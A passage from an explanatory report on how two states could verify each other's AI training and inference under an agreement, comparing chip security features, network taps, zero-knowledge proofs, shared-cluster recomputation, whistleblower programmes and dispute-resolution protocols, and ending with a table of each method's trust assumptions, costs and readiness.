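Baker and colleagues combine most of these methods in a scheme with six layers:

1. Security features inside the AI chips sign records of what the chips did.
2. Network taps sample the data that chips or servers exchange, and trusted computers compare it with the declared work.
3. Power meters and other sensors measure total activity, while a trusted cluster recomputes part of the declared work.
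4. Whistleblower programmes encourage staff to report violations.
5. Inspectors interview staff and look for contradictions.
6. National intelligence agencies collect their own evidence.

The three layers that rely on people need the least new technology. Hundreds of people work on a large model, and the papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively. To protect whistleblowers, A could regularly send staff to an office that B secures, so that a visit wouldn't mark anyone as an informer. A small, loyal and closely watched team could still keep a secret, and AI systems may reduce the number of people a project needs.

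Zero-knowledge proofs support only the first two of the four claims from the previous section, so they are not one of the six layers, each of which must by definition be able to check all four. But they could replace recomputation in the third layer, and then A's weights would never have to enter a shared cluster.

Baker and colleagues probably relied on other methods because they thought proofs required too much computation and revealed the model's architecture. The amount of computation is now a much weaker reason to avoid proofs for inference, though not for training, and most systems still reveal the architecture.

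No published revision of the scheme appears to account for these results. At the May 2026 workshop, Baker proposed the memory test from the previous section. That test could use cryptographic proofs that a chip has erased its memory, which is different from proving a model's answers.

### Where the two camps disagree

Advocates of proofs can point out that special hardware would take at least twice as long to build as sampled proofs of training, by the estimates of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. A proof of inference works on chips that A already owns, no matter who made them. It can also convince a third state, whereas a result from a trusted cluster convinces only those who trust the people who guarded the cluster.

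Advocates of hardware and recomputation can argue that these methods cost less and cover more than proofs. A trusted execution environment could cover every answer, and a cluster could recheck hundreds of thousands of answers a day. Recomputation also works for training runs and scientific work that nobody can yet prove in full. Even with proofs, B needs physical access to count A's chips.

The choice mainly depends on whether A will let its weights into a room that B's staff help to run. If A will, recomputation gives B much more evidence for the same money. If it won't, a proof is the only one of these methods that gives B strong evidence about a particular answer without requiring B to trust A's chips or see the weights. A state would probably be most reluctant to share its best model, which is also the one its rival most wants to check.

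### Combining the methods

The two states could use checks that take little compute for most answers and save full proofs for disputes. Suppose the shared cluster gets a different answer from the one A recorded. A says that B's staff tampered with the cluster, and B says that A swapped the model. Another run in the same cluster wouldn't settle this, but a proof would. FlashProve needs about a minute to prove a single request, so A could easily respond to a few disputes a day. This works best if A deploys the integer version, because a floating-point answer might not match the proof even if A is honest.

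For long computations, the states could first find the exact point of disagreement. *Towards Verifiable AI* includes a protocol for two servers that give different answers, assuming at least one is honest. The servers compare their records at the halfway point. If the records match, the error is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. They keep halving the disputed part until one step remains, which takes about 20 rounds for a million-step computation. With a zero-knowledge version, A would then have to prove only that step.

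*Seal, Then Sample* allows a similar escalation. A could prove some pieces of a model first and, if B became suspicious, prove the rest from the same commitments. In a test on TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, proving seven of the 47 pieces took 22% of the time needed to prove all of them.

With proofs on demand, B asks for a proof only if the quick check finds a problem, so an attacker who can fool that check never has to produce one. B should therefore also ask for proofs of some randomly chosen answers that passed the check.

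| Method | What B must trust | What A reveals | Added computing | Readiness at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full proof of an answer | Mathematics and B's own verifier | Usually the architecture | 41 to 94 times the plain computation | Working prototypes, mostly for short texts |
| Sampled proof of a training run | Mathematics, network taps and random sampling | Approximate size of the model | 2 to 10% of the training cost (designers' estimate) | Design only |
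| Trusted execution environment | The chip's designer, manufacturer and key managers, and guards against physical attack | Hash of the software | Low | In existing chips, but weak against a state and unsuited to the largest models |
| Recomputation in a shared cluster | The cluster's chips and staff | Weights and logs enter the cluster, but only a short result leaves | About one extra run for each checked job | Possible for inference, but the shared cluster is a proposal |
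| Statistical check | The same as for recomputation, plus a tolerance | The same as for recomputation | Up to one extra run for each checked job | Tested on small models |
| Opening random paths | An unproved claim that forgery is hard | Weights and intermediate results on each path | Milliseconds per answer | Tested on 7 billion weights |
| Proving random pieces | Mathematics, a secret set-up and random sampling | Possibly some information about the weights | 22% of a full proof in one test | One run on 70 billion weights |
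| Power meters | The meters and their seals | Power use over time | Almost none | Methods for interpreting the readings are incomplete |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Staff who are willing to talk or bad at lying | Answers to an agreed set of questions | None | Could start quickly, but effectiveness is uncertain |
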